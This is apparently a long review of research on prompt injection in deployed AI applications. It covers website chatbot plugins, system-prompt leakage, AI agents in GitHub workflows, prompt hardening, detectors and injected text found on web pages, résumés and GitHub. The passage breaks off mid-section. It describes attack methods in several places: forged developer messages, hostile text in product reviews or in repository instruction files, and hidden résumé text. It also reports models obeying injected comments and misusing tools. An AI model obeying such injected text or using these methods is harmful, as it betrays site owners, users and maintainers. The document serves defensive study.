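Eight of the 17 plugins had a basic security flaw. They relied on the visitor's browser to supply the conversation history and never checked that it was genuine. A visitor could therefore forge earlier chatbot replies and, with seven of the eight, add messages that seemed to come from the developer. The instruction hierarchy doesn't stop forged developer messages, because the model is trained to give the highest priority to messages with that label. The eight plugins ran on about 8,000 sites, roughly three quarters of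 the total.

Fifteen plugins could also read the website's own pages to answer questions, and they did not separate the owner's text from text that strangers had posted there. Only one passed this material to the model in the low-authority slot meant for tool output. Seven gave it system-level authority, including the two most popular plugins. By April 2025 they ran on about 12,900 of the 17,474 sites, according to published counts. But for most of the commercial plugins, Kaya and colleagues could not see what reached the model and had to infer the slot from the chatbot's answers. Some site owners may also never have switched on the page-reading feature.

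### Customer reviews as a way in

Kaya and colleagues tested how often text posted by strangers reaches a chatbot. They randomly picked 100 e-commerce sites with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Customers could post reviews or comments on 41 of the sites, and 36 of those displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the 36 chatbots about existing reviews, for example why a certain customer had complained, and 13 answered with details from the reviews.

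This is one of the few direct measurements of exposure. With a sample of 100 shops, the 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 21%. The true figure is probably higher than the measured 13%, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots declined to discuss customers. The researchers also checked only reviews and comments on product pages, though guest posts, support threads and social media feeds can also contain text from strangers. Most of the other 87 shops passed because they displayed no reviews, which was true of 64 of the 100.

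The audit doesn't show that a hostile review would have worked, because Kaya and colleagues tested such attacks only on a simulated shop of their own. But this plugin apparently adds retrieved text to the system prompt, as the Pr. Vivian prompt does. Strangers had already written some of the text in these 13 shops, whereas an attack on Pr. Vivian would require a stranger to have written something in the indexed folder.

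What an attacker could gain depends on what the chatbot can do. Until early 2025, most of these chatbots could only talk. The most popular plugin added tools in February 2025, and by April at least 144 of the chatbots using it had tools enabled. The most common ready-made tools were web search (43 chatbots) and appointment booking (40). Another kind, found on 42 chatbots, was custom tools that the site's developers built for jobs such as tracking orders.

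### What 219 recovered system prompts had in common

Kaya and colleagues also tried to recover the system prompts of 300 random sites that used the same plugin. Asking directly for the prompt worked on 1% of them. Exploiting the unchecked history worked on about 55%, and combining two versions of that method recovered 219 prompts (73%).

The researchers had no original prompts to compare with the recovered ones, so they counted an attempt as successful when the answer contained at least three sentences that read like a system prompt. A model can make up a plausible prompt, which would inflate the count. But 31% of the recovered prompts were exact copies of published templates, which a model could hardly have produced by chance.

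In total, 76% of the prompts were near-copies of templates, mostly the plugin maker's own. Owners typically added a name for the chatbot, the business's address or a tone of voice such as "sassy". The templates are short, unlike the leaked prompts of flagship chatbots, which run to thousands of words.

| Closest template | Share of recovered prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Support agent, without firm limits on other tasks | 36% |
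| Hardened: stay in role and do nothing unrelated to it | 33% |
| A "document" that the visitor converses with | 27% |
| Helpful assistant, with a warning about tricks | 4% |

About 97% of the prompts told the chatbot to decline off-topic questions (an appendix to the paper gives roughly 96%). This is consistent with the 36% without firm limits, because that template also has a line about refusing questions that the supplied information doesn't cover. It lacks a rule against unrelated tasks, such as writing code at the shop's expense. In laboratory tests by Kaya and colleagues, this difference in wording affected how easily a chatbot took on such tasks.

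The sample probably underrepresents careful prompts. The most common cause of the 81 failures was the chatbot refusing to answer, and some chatbots may have refused because their prompts were stricter. The 33% is therefore best read as the share of revealed prompts that were hardened.

Because so many owners copy templates, a few paragraphs written by one company largely determine how thousands of chatbots behave. A stereotype in one of those paragraphs would reach all of those chatbots. Kaya and colleagues didn't look for biased wording, but they found that about 5% of the prompts told the chatbot to collect personal details such as names and contact information, which also go to the model's provider.

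### Safeguards, disclosure and fixes

Because testing other people's websites raises an ethical problem, the researchers attached their contact details to every request, put up a public page that explained the study and how to opt out, and kept the recovered prompts within the team. They worked only in their own temporary chat sessions and left only entries in the plugins' logs. They studied tools by reading information that the plugin already exposed rather than by questioning the chatbots, which might have triggered a real booking or notification.

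In October 2024 the researchers told the makers of all eight plugins about the unchecked history, and four replied within three days. The maker of the most popular plugin moved the history to its own servers and by December had adopted stricter templates, which forbid coding. The maker of the second most popular plugin replied that some customers' workflows depend on modifying messages. It left the flaw in place but now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other six had either not replied or not yet acted.

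By the counts for April 2025, the seven unfixed plugins ran on about 5,700 sites, a third of the total. Without one company's fix, the affected share would still have been about three quarters. Kaya and colleagues reported the risk from strangers' text in web pages to the makers of the two most popular plugins, but neither had taken steps against it.

### Custom chatbots on the large platforms

The first tests of live applications date from 2023. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) reports successful attacks on 31 of 36 commercial applications. In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023), Yu, Shu and colleagues extracted the system prompt from 97.2% of 216 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and files.

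Later and much larger tests have found leak rates nearly as high. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) found that 92.90% of 14,904 custom GPTs leaked their system prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked, with rates ranging from 81.0% to 93.5% by platform.

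Where possible, Yang and colleagues asked the developer to confirm that the leaked text was the real prompt. Otherwise, they counted it as a leak only if the same query produced consistent text in at least seven of ten attempts and two researchers independently agreed that it was one.

About 52% of the leaking applications had prompts that included an instruction not to reveal them. Such instructions don't guarantee secrecy, but they may still help. To tell, one would need to know what share of the 136 applications that did not leak had one too, which Yang and colleagues don't report. If nearly all of them did, the instruction would look quite helpful.

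For most applications, a leak mainly lets a competitor copy the product. Every leaked prompt revealed how its application worked, 4.7% revealed material from the developer's private documents, and 1.6% (about 17 applications) revealed secrets such as access keys for paid services. One of these was a popular travel planner whose developer had pasted a key for a mapping service into the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service on the developer's account.

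All six platforms acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety issues don't suit a bug bounty programme, because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly.

The results of the 2025 study of custom GPTs also depended heavily on the attack. Each GPT faced seven attacks. Role-play worked on 96.51% of them and phishing on 91.22%, but only 2.47% were "fully compromised". The study's finding that 95% lacked adequate defences combines prompt injection with tests that are closer to jailbreaking, so it doesn't measure how common either weakness is.

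### AI agents in software build pipelines

The consequences can be worse when the model acts on a software project. The GitHub Actions service runs a project's routine jobs automatically, for instance when someone reports a bug (an "issue") or proposes a code change (a "pull request"). A file called a workflow defines each job. Many projects now use an AI agent to label bug reports or review proposed changes. The agent reads text from strangers and may have credentials that let it edit the project.

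In *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 post for the security company Aikido, Daelman reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows vulnerable to prompt injection, as did Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent. Google fixed the repository within four days. According to CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*, the same weakness affected workflows built with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference, and outsiders could trigger some of them just by filing an issue.

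Daelman doesn't say how many companies or workflows Aikido examined, so his finding can't be used to calculate a rate. He writes that only some workflows had a confirmed route for an attack. Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws. By default, Claude Code and Codex run only for people who already have permission to edit the project. According to the original post, a project's own maintainers have to change settings to override the agents' default protections. CyberScoop calls these settings commands, which sounds as though an attacker could use them.

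For *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories and built a program that traces text from outsiders through each one. The program flags a workflow if no check keeps outsiders away and their text reaches either an agent that can take actions or a model whose answer controls a later step. It flagged 519 cases. The researchers read each one and judged 496 exploitable, which is 3.7% of the workflows collected.

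The cases were spread very unevenly across components. The rates in the table are the published number of cases for each component divided by the number of workflows that use it, assuming each case is a separate workflow.

| Component | Workflows using it | Exploitable cases | Share | Can limit who triggers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
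| Claude Code, base version | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| Codex | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Claude Code | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

Components with a built-in limit on who can trigger them have much lower rates. The limit is probably not the only reason, since people use AI Inference for jobs like summarising new issues, which require it to process strangers' text. Copying may also play a part. Of the 26 cases in which maintainers responded, seven were in files named summary.yml that passed new issues to AI Inference, and these look like copies of one example. The 26 also include workflows in OpenAI's Codex repository and in an OWASP project.

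Wang and colleagues found such a limit in only 21 of the 1,033 components they examined, but those 21 include Claude Code and Codex, which together account for 43% of the workflows.

Wang and colleagues read the workflows but did not attack them, so the 3.7% rate assumes that a model will give in to a determined attacker. The rate also depends on what they count as a case. Aikido's published detection rules raised 1,658 alerts on the same workflows, which would give a rate of 12%, but caught only 73 of the 496 confirmed cases. Wang and colleagues also checked 400 alerts that came from Aikido's rules or three other tools but not from their own program, and found 13 real cases.

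### Attacks on real workflows

Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, ran attacks only on repositories that they created for the purpose and then deleted. For each run, they set up a working project, submitted the attack as an outsider would, let GitHub run the workflow, and checked the result. They tested eleven attacks on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The attacks were meant to steal credentials, make a reviewer overlook a security flaw, expose the names of private projects, or run up the owner's bill.

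Not every attack applied to every workflow. The researchers tried 23 combinations, of which 15 (65%) succeeded, and every provider was vulnerable to at least one attack that they rated as high severity. They ran each combination five times per model and got the same result every time on GitHub.

Attacks worked more often when they were placed in a file of the kind in which agents look for a project's standing instructions. These attacks worked in 14 of 18 pairings of an attack with a model, compared with 5 of 32 for attacks in the text of an issue or pull request, excluding attacks meant to run up the owner's bill. An outsider could include such a file in a proposed change, and the agent treated it as the owner's guidance before anyone had accepted the change. As with the chatbot plugins, the surrounding software gave an outsider's text the same authority as the developer's.

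Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the file attacks that had worked on older models from the same companies, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. This affects the headline rate, which counts a combination as a success if the attack worked on any tested model. Counting only the newest model tested in each combination lowers the successes from 15 of 23 to 8 of 23, or 35%. Four of those eight are the same attack, in which a very long pull request runs up the owner's bill by giving the agent a lot of work. It cost about $1.11 each time and arguably isn't prompt injection, since the agent keeps doing its job.

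The 65% and 35% figures don't measure how common these weaknesses are, because Isbarov and colleagues chose the attacks and the workflows. They also studied only setups in which an outsider's contribution starts the agent without anyone's approval. For the Google workflow, they replaced the default trigger with one that gives the agent access to the project's secrets, an option that Google documents with a security warning.

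The researchers also tested defences on nine of the attacks. A one-line setting that stops GitHub from leaving a credential in the agent's working folder blocked three and had no drawbacks. Adding limits on the agent's tools and removing instruction files left two attacks working, though the agent then failed one of five legitimate tasks. Refusing to run the agent for unknown contributors stopped those two, but it also denies those contributors the service. The researchers reported the vulnerabilities to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing.

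### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What it counted | What counted as a failure | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rzig and colleagues | Prompts from source code | Any of 42 fixed attacks produces a set string | 10.75% |
| *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* | Commercial applications | Any of five aims succeeds | 86% |
| Yang and colleagues | Custom chatbots | The system prompt leaks | 89% |
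| Kaya and colleagues | Chatbots using one plugin | The system prompt leaks | 73% |
| Kaya and colleagues | Online shops using that plugin | Customer reviews reach the chatbot | 13% |
| Wang and colleagues | Coding workflows | Outsiders could steer an agent or a later step | 3.7% |
| Isbarov and colleagues | Pairs of attack and workflow | At least one tested model gives in | 65% |

Part of the gap between 10.75% and 89% comes from the studies attacking different targets. Every custom chatbot takes free text from anyone who opens it, while many of the prompts that Rzig and colleagues tested have no placeholder or are only fragments.

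The attacker's aim probably matters more. To reveal its system prompt, a model only has to repeat text already in its input. Other attacks require it to abandon its task and produce an unrelated string, and a model can resist one kind of attack but not the other. No study seems to have tried both on the same large set of live applications.

Attackers also differed in skill and access. Among chatbots that used the same plugin, the leak rate was 1% when the attacker simply asked and 73% when the attacker exploited the unchecked history. The 2023 tests of commercial applications used a program that revised its attack after each failure, while Rzig and colleagues sent the same 42 attacks to every prompt.

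The measured rate also depends on the number of attempts. If a chatbot leaks its prompt half the time, independently of earlier attempts, Yu and colleagues would have had an 87.5% chance of counting it as vulnerable, because they allowed three attempts. When Yang and colleagues couldn't reach the developer, they required seven leaks in ten attempts, which the same chatbot would meet only 17% of the time for any one query. Yang and colleagues' high rate is therefore hard to explain by luck, although they did try several queries on each application.

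Some working applications are no easier to attack than their prompts alone. Of the five applications that resisted attack in 2023, one processed the model's output so heavily that simple attacks failed, and three used specialised models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, ran seven models in one purpose-built web application and found that susceptibility varied substantially by model.

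Isbarov and colleagues directly measured how an agent's environment affects whether attacks succeed, by comparing real runs on GitHub with runs in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates an agent's tools. Attacks succeeded on GitHub in 14 of 69 test cases. Ten of these failed in AgentDojo, mostly because its simulated computer held no credentials to steal. Another eight attacks succeeded in AgentDojo, but GitHub's restrictions blocked them.

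Another attack changed which version of a project users would download. It worked in all five runs from the project owner's account. When the researchers repeated the attack from an outsider's account, GitHub never started the workflow.

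## Whether rewriting the prompt removes the weakness

Rewriting a prompt usually removes gendered wording, but it fixes fewer than half of injection weaknesses. Rzig and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the faulty prompts they had found, which fixed 68.29% of the biased prompts and 41.81% of those vulnerable to injection. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers used the same test to guide the rewriting and to judge whether it had worked. Developers can often do more to prevent injection by changing where outside text goes or which model processes it.

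### How PromptDoctor repairs a prompt

Rzig and colleagues call their tool PromptDoctor. When its detector flags a prompt as biased or bias-prone, GPT-4o writes five new versions and the detector checks each one. PromptDoctor rewrites any version the detector still flags, for up to ten rounds, and stops early once it has five versions that pass for the developer to choose from.

To fix an injection weakness, GPT-4o writes five versions of the prompt meant to withstand a specific attack. PromptDoctor checks that each version keeps the original placeholders, then runs all 42 attacks against it. The process repeats until one version withstands them all. This usually took several rounds and was expensive. Prompts with fewer vulnerable placeholders were easier to fix.

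By the counts inferred earlier, PromptDoctor repaired 53 of the 64 cases of gender bias (82.81%), 2 of the 16 cases of race bias (12.5%), one of the two cases of sexuality bias, and 97 of the 232 prompts vulnerable to injection. If developers accepted every repair, the share of prompts in the sample that are vulnerable to injection would fall from 10.75% to about 6.3%, and the share that are biased from 3.46% to about 1.1%.

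The repaired LinkedIn prompt asks for a summary of "their career path" and facts about "them", and is otherwise unchanged. This repair clearly worked. It's harder to tell whether changing KC from a friendly secretary to a "friendly administrative assistant" did. Asked for KC's hobbies, the model now answered painting, gardening and hiking, which Rzig and colleagues consider a mix of male and female hobbies. But that is only one answer, and a model may well associate the new job title with women too.

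Rzig and colleagues attribute the poor result for race to the small number of cases. A small sample makes the rate uncertain but doesn't explain why it is so low. The 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 16 runs from about 2% to 38%, far below the rate for gender. A likelier reason is that about 14 of the 16 race cases were only bias-prone, while about 52 of the 64 gender cases were explicit, so GPT-4o had a word to replace. Breaking the repairs down into explicit and bias-prone cases would show whether this is the reason.

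### The same test guided and graded the repair

If GPT-4o fails to detect some kind of stereotype, it can replace wording it flags with wording that is just as biased, and then classify the result as unbiased. Some of the flagged prompts were probably never biased, and "repairing" one of those only means finding a version that GPT-4o doesn't flag.

The injection test doesn't rely on GPT-4o's opinion, but a prompt can pass it by luck. Suppose a prompt gives way to only one of the 42 attacks, and only on half of the attempts. Even if rewriting changed nothing, each new version would have a 50% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the first five passes would be

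$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%.$$

Some of the 97 successes may have been borderline cases like this, and Rzig and colleagues don't mention retesting the versions that passed. The roughly 135 prompts that never produced a passing version were clearly not borderline.

GPT-4o also rewrote the prompts to counter a particular attack, and the final test included that attack. A rewritten prompt may therefore block that attack without being harder to hijack in general. A fairer test would include some attacks that were held back during rewriting. A person could check the 56 repaired prompts for bias by reading them.

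### Whether the repaired prompts still do their job

A prompt that told the model to answer "OK" to everything would probably withstand all 42 attacks, and PromptDoctor would count it as hardened if it kept its placeholders. GPT-4o presumably wrote nothing this extreme, but the loop has no check that would reject such a prompt.

Rzig and colleagues print only one hardened prompt, and it looks reasonable. The original asked for a JSON array of questions and answers "given the context below". The new version keeps both placeholders, tells the model to use only the provided context, and forbids extraneous instructions or actions. The researchers write that it keeps the original's intent and meaning, which seems roughly right, although the added word "only" could lead to fewer or poorer questions when the context has little detail.

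PromptDoctor's third function rewrites prompts to improve their performance, but a rewrite can change the task. One original prompt was "Answer like the rapper drake", followed by the user's text. The "optimized" version treats the user's text as the opening of a rap verse and asks the model to finish it in four lines, so someone who asked a question would get more verse instead of an answer. PromptDoctor could also have scored the repaired prompts on their original tasks, but the published results include no such scores.

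### Hardened wording in a simulated shop

Kaya and colleagues tested the kind of wording developers already use. They built a chatbot for a water bottle shop and gave it three system prompts: an "insecure" one based on the common support-agent template, one based on the common hardened template, and a version of the hardened one that also explicitly forbids coding. They ran each combination ten times on each of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

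The attacker wanted the chatbot to write a short program, reveal its system prompt, and misuse a tool. The tool posts a notice in one channel of the company's internal chat when a customer mentions certain topics. The attacker wanted it to post a link in a channel that everyone in the company could read.

The table gives the average number of successes in ten runs when the attacker could send only ordinary user messages.

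| Attacker's aim | Insecure prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened, coding forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated task | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal the system prompt | 2.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Misuse the tool | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The paper's text gives the first figure as approximately 20% of cases, but its results table shows 11 successes in 110 runs, or 10%. Ten of the 11 came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and one from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other nine models never wrote the program under any of the prompts, so hardening could not improve their results. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardening cut the number of successes from ten in ten runs to zero.

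Hardening also stopped nearly all the leaks in these tests. Kaya and colleagues describe the models' resistance to leaking as moderate regardless of hardening, but that description fits the tests with forged messages better.

In the tool tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the three Gemini models posted the link in every run, whatever the system prompt, while the other seven models did so in 4 of 210 runs. Replacing one of those four models with one of the other seven would have helped far more than rewording the prompt.

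The hardened prompt forbids unrelated tasks, but posting notices is part of this chatbot's job, so that rule doesn't block it. Kaya and colleagues also had a model separately harden the tool's own instructions, for example by allowing only the preset channel and topics. Attack success then fell by 40% to 75%. A developer could go further and set the channel in the program's code, so that the model can't choose another.

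Hardening worked less well when a plugin let visitors forge the chatbot's earlier replies. Attempts to divert the chatbot succeeded 5.9 times in ten before hardening, 3.8 with the hardened prompt, and 1.5 when that prompt forbade coding. Tool misuse rose from 4.8 times in ten to 6.7 with the hardened prompt and 7.1 when it forbade coding. The hardened prompts may not have caused that rise, but they didn't prevent the attack.

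### Giving outside text less authority

In another test by Kaya and colleagues, the customer was innocent and the attack was in a comment on a product page. The comment told the chatbot to search for a rival brand and show the links. The researchers varied how the page's text reached the model, with these average successes in ten runs:

| Where the page's text went | Insecure prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened prompt, text inside tags |
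| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of the system prompt | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Separate user message | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Tool message | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Moving the text from the system prompt to a tool message helped much more than hardening did. Doing both cut successes from 4.1 to 0.6. Tags around the text then made no clear difference (7 successes in 110 runs without them, 10 with them). Tags helped a lot when the text was in a separate system message, lowering successes from 3.8 to 0.8 with the insecure prompt.

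Hardening the prompt made GPT-4o much more vulnerable in this test when the page's text was in a user message. The attack never worked with the insecure prompt, but it worked in nine of ten runs with the hardened one and in all ten when the prompt also forbade coding. The hardened template tells the chatbot to rely only on the material it receives, which may have made the comment seem more authoritative. A developer would have had to retest the chatbot to notice the change.

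A more capable model can also do worse if the application puts outside text in the system prompt. When the comment was there, Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed it in nine of ten runs with the insecure prompt, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to stronger models following system-prompt instructions better. In a tool message, the same comment worked on Sonnet 4 only once. If a program sends the Pr. Vivian prompt as a system prompt, with the passages already in it, switching to a more capable model could increase the risk.

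Another option is to keep strangers' text away from the model. Kaya and colleagues built a tool that finds the parts of a web page where customers post. On three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm, at about five cents a page. But the chatbot can then no longer answer questions about reviews.

### Marking where the data begins and ends

In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) tested how well models tell pasted text from the user's own words when there is no attacker. They gave 20 models 300 editing jobs. In each one, the user asks for an edit, pastes some text and types a casual remark underneath. The model should leave the remark out of the edited text. But in one job, where the user had typed "I barely slept last night" under a technical question, DeepSeek V4 Pro added a line about a sleepless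 night to the question.

These are the shares of edits that wrongly included the remark, for the three frontier models in the study:

| Model | New line only | Blank line | Markers around the text | Markers and an instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0% | 36.7% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 32.3% | 3.0% | 0% |

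A blank line didn't significantly help any of the 20 models, and three did significantly worse with it. Markers significantly helped 19 of them. The true error rates could be higher, because the automatic scoring may miss remarks that a model paraphrases.

Adding the instruction to leave out anything beyond the markers led to invalid syntax in 16 of 50 Python programs edited by Claude Opus 4.8, compared with none when the prompt had only the markers. In half of those 16, Opus had copied the marker lines into the code, and a script could easily remove those lines.

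In this mistake the model treats a person's words as data, which is the reverse of injection, so the rates can't be used as injection rates. They do show that leading models from 2026 still have to infer, sometimes wrongly, where one source ends and another begins. The inference seems to depend partly on style. When Panthi and colleagues replaced the casual remark with one that suited the pasted text, such as a code comment after code, the error rate for Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 19% to 56%. That fits the argument by Ye and colleagues that models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds.

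The lesson for developers is to use markers rather than spacing alone. Panthi and colleagues tested only one format, in which each marker contained a short code that didn't appear in the pasted text. The row of dashes in the Vivian prompt is weaker in one respect, because it marks where the passages begin but not where they end.

### Screening the text first

An application can also check text for injections before the model reads it. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight existing detectors with a new one. Two of the eight missed about a tenth of the attacks but also flagged a third or more of the clean texts. The other six missed between 32% and 76% of the attacks.

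PIShield, the researchers' own detector, missed 1.4% of injections and raised false alarms on 0.5% of clean texts. It runs the text through a small open model and checks the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, for signs of an instruction. If one text in 1,000 contained an injection, PIShield would raise about five false alarms for every real one. That may be acceptable for a shop that can discard a suspicious review, but it is less acceptable for an assistant that has to process every email.

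### How far newer models solve the problem

The best evidence on newer models comes from system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 99.79% of indirect ones. The earlier model in the comparison resisted 96.23% of indirect injections.

An outside test gave a less favorable result. The security company Gray Swan develops attacks on AI systems and ran a large public competition in indirect injection with researchers from AI companies and government institutes (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contests, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

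Failures on indirect injection fell about eighteenfold in OpenAI's own test, but the attack success rate in Gray Swan's test fell only about threefold. Part of the difference comes from allowing 15 attempts. OpenAI also used GPT-Red, an automated attacker, both to train the model and to evaluate it in the internal test. This is a milder version of PromptDoctor's problem, so Gray Swan's figure is probably the better guide.

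Anthropic's models have done even better. The Decoder reports that in Gray Swan's test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reports that none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios worked. These figures aren't strictly comparable with OpenAI's because the attacks and safeguards may differ.

Results also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct injection into GPT-5.6, but higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content. Fixed sets of attacks generally understate what a determined attacker can do. VentureBeat reports that in one graphical computer-use test without extra safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt but 78.6% of the time within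 200 attempts.

The wording of a system prompt still affects these newer models. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat service improved how Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. However, those tests are closer to tests of jailbreaking than of prompt injection.

The 10.75% rate that Rzig and colleagues measured on GPT-4o is therefore a poor estimate for a leading model from late 2026. Their 42 attacks were already known by January 2025, and companies now train their models against far more inventive ones. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. In the same test, the rate for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 would probably be far below 10.75%.

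It might not be close to zero, though, because Rzig and colleagues sent each prompt and its attack as a single text, while the instruction hierarchy depends on separate messages. The published figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 don't report that arrangement separately, and results from Panthi and colleagues suggest that it remains difficult for models.

The old rate is more relevant to software that still uses an old model. Developers don't always upgrade. When Kaya and colleagues checked 200 websites in September 2024, two of the chatbots had stopped working because they were still set to use models the provider had withdrawn.

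## Injected text found in the wild and the step from rates to risk

A weak prompt does harm only if hostile text reaches it, and researchers have rarely found such text in the public places they have searched. They found injected text on about eight web pages in a million, and an attack on a coding agent in about one of every 3.3 million items on GitHub. Hidden text is more common in résumés. About 1% contain some meant to sway screening software, though most of it is keywords rather than instructions.

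### Web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. That half covers 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They found 27,860 matching passages, but many were in tutorials or news stories about prompt injection. After review, 12,075 genuine instances remained, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

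The researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which raised the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. These queries returned only servers that matched a phrase, so the larger total cannot be converted into a rate. A later study of GitHub nevertheless divides it by the 1.2 billion addresses and gets about 13 instances per million. The Common Crawl instances alone give about 10 per million.

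Website operators placed 81% of the Common Crawl instances on their own sites. Another 18% were in material supplied by other people, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and similar posts. So only about a fifth fit the usual picture of a stranger inserting text into someone else's site.

The purposes below cover all 15,387 instances. They add up to more than that because one instance can have several.

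| Apparent purpose | Instances |
| --- | --- |
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 |
| Stop it reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Make a bot reveal that it is a bot | 3,096 |
| Replace its task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive. But its main targets are programs that collect web pages in bulk, and a website operator who wants to spoil their copies would probably call it self-defence.

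The number of pages is also a poor guide to the number of people involved. The instances come from only 363 templates, and 54 of those account for 95% of the instances. One template appears on 1,463 pages across only two hosts.

The researchers tested 100 different injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Some of the low rates in other formats are partly due to pages that were too long for the model to process. About half of all the instances are in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page, so an application that reads only the page's text never receives them.

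A search for known English phrases misses paraphrases, injections in other languages, and sites that show their injections only to AI agents. The true rate is therefore higher than eight pages in a million, by an unknown amount.

### Résumés

David C's example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV is realistic. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company. Their detector looks for text people can't see, such as white letters on a white page, and a language model then judges whether the candidate hid it on purpose. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03%.

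Most of the flagged résumés contain no instruction. In the collection's two datasets, 90.5% and 95.7% of them hide only material such as skill lists, invented experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement. The researchers call this "data injection". It may well mislead a screening program, but it is an old trick against keyword searches and was already present in 2019. If only hidden instructions count as prompt injection, about 140 résumés qualify, or 0.07%.

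Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but their own checks don't quite support that, because the true share could be slightly lower or much higher. They estimate that about 14% of the detector's flags are wrong. In the 62,029 résumés that they also ran through a second detector, the first raised about 110 false alarms and missed 41 cases that the second caught. They then read 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no further misses. But that result is compatible with up to about 3% of such résumés containing injected text, which would make the true share roughly four times the published one.

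*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University news article (Kingery, 2026), reports that the number of résumés with injected text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Their share of all résumés fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0% in the dataset that covers those months. If both figures are right, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold, which explains the whole rise. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the share was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, about 1.2% in 2024 and 0.67% in late 2025.

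Nobody knows whether the hidden text got anyone hired. The researchers chose not to test it on hireEZ's live system, and people make all the final screening decisions there. Some applicants may not have known about the text, because free résumé templates can contain it.

The effect also depends on how the screening program handles the résumé. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) attacked a screener with synthetic résumés and counted an attack as successful only when it changed the outcome. Keeping the résumé in a separate channel from the instructions stopped every attack. With a full set of filters but no such separation, 16.7% of attacks still succeeded.

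### Hidden text on GitHub

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. About two thirds of these are a complete record of the public issues and pull requests that people opened from June to September 2026. The rest come from a partial archive going back to August 2025.

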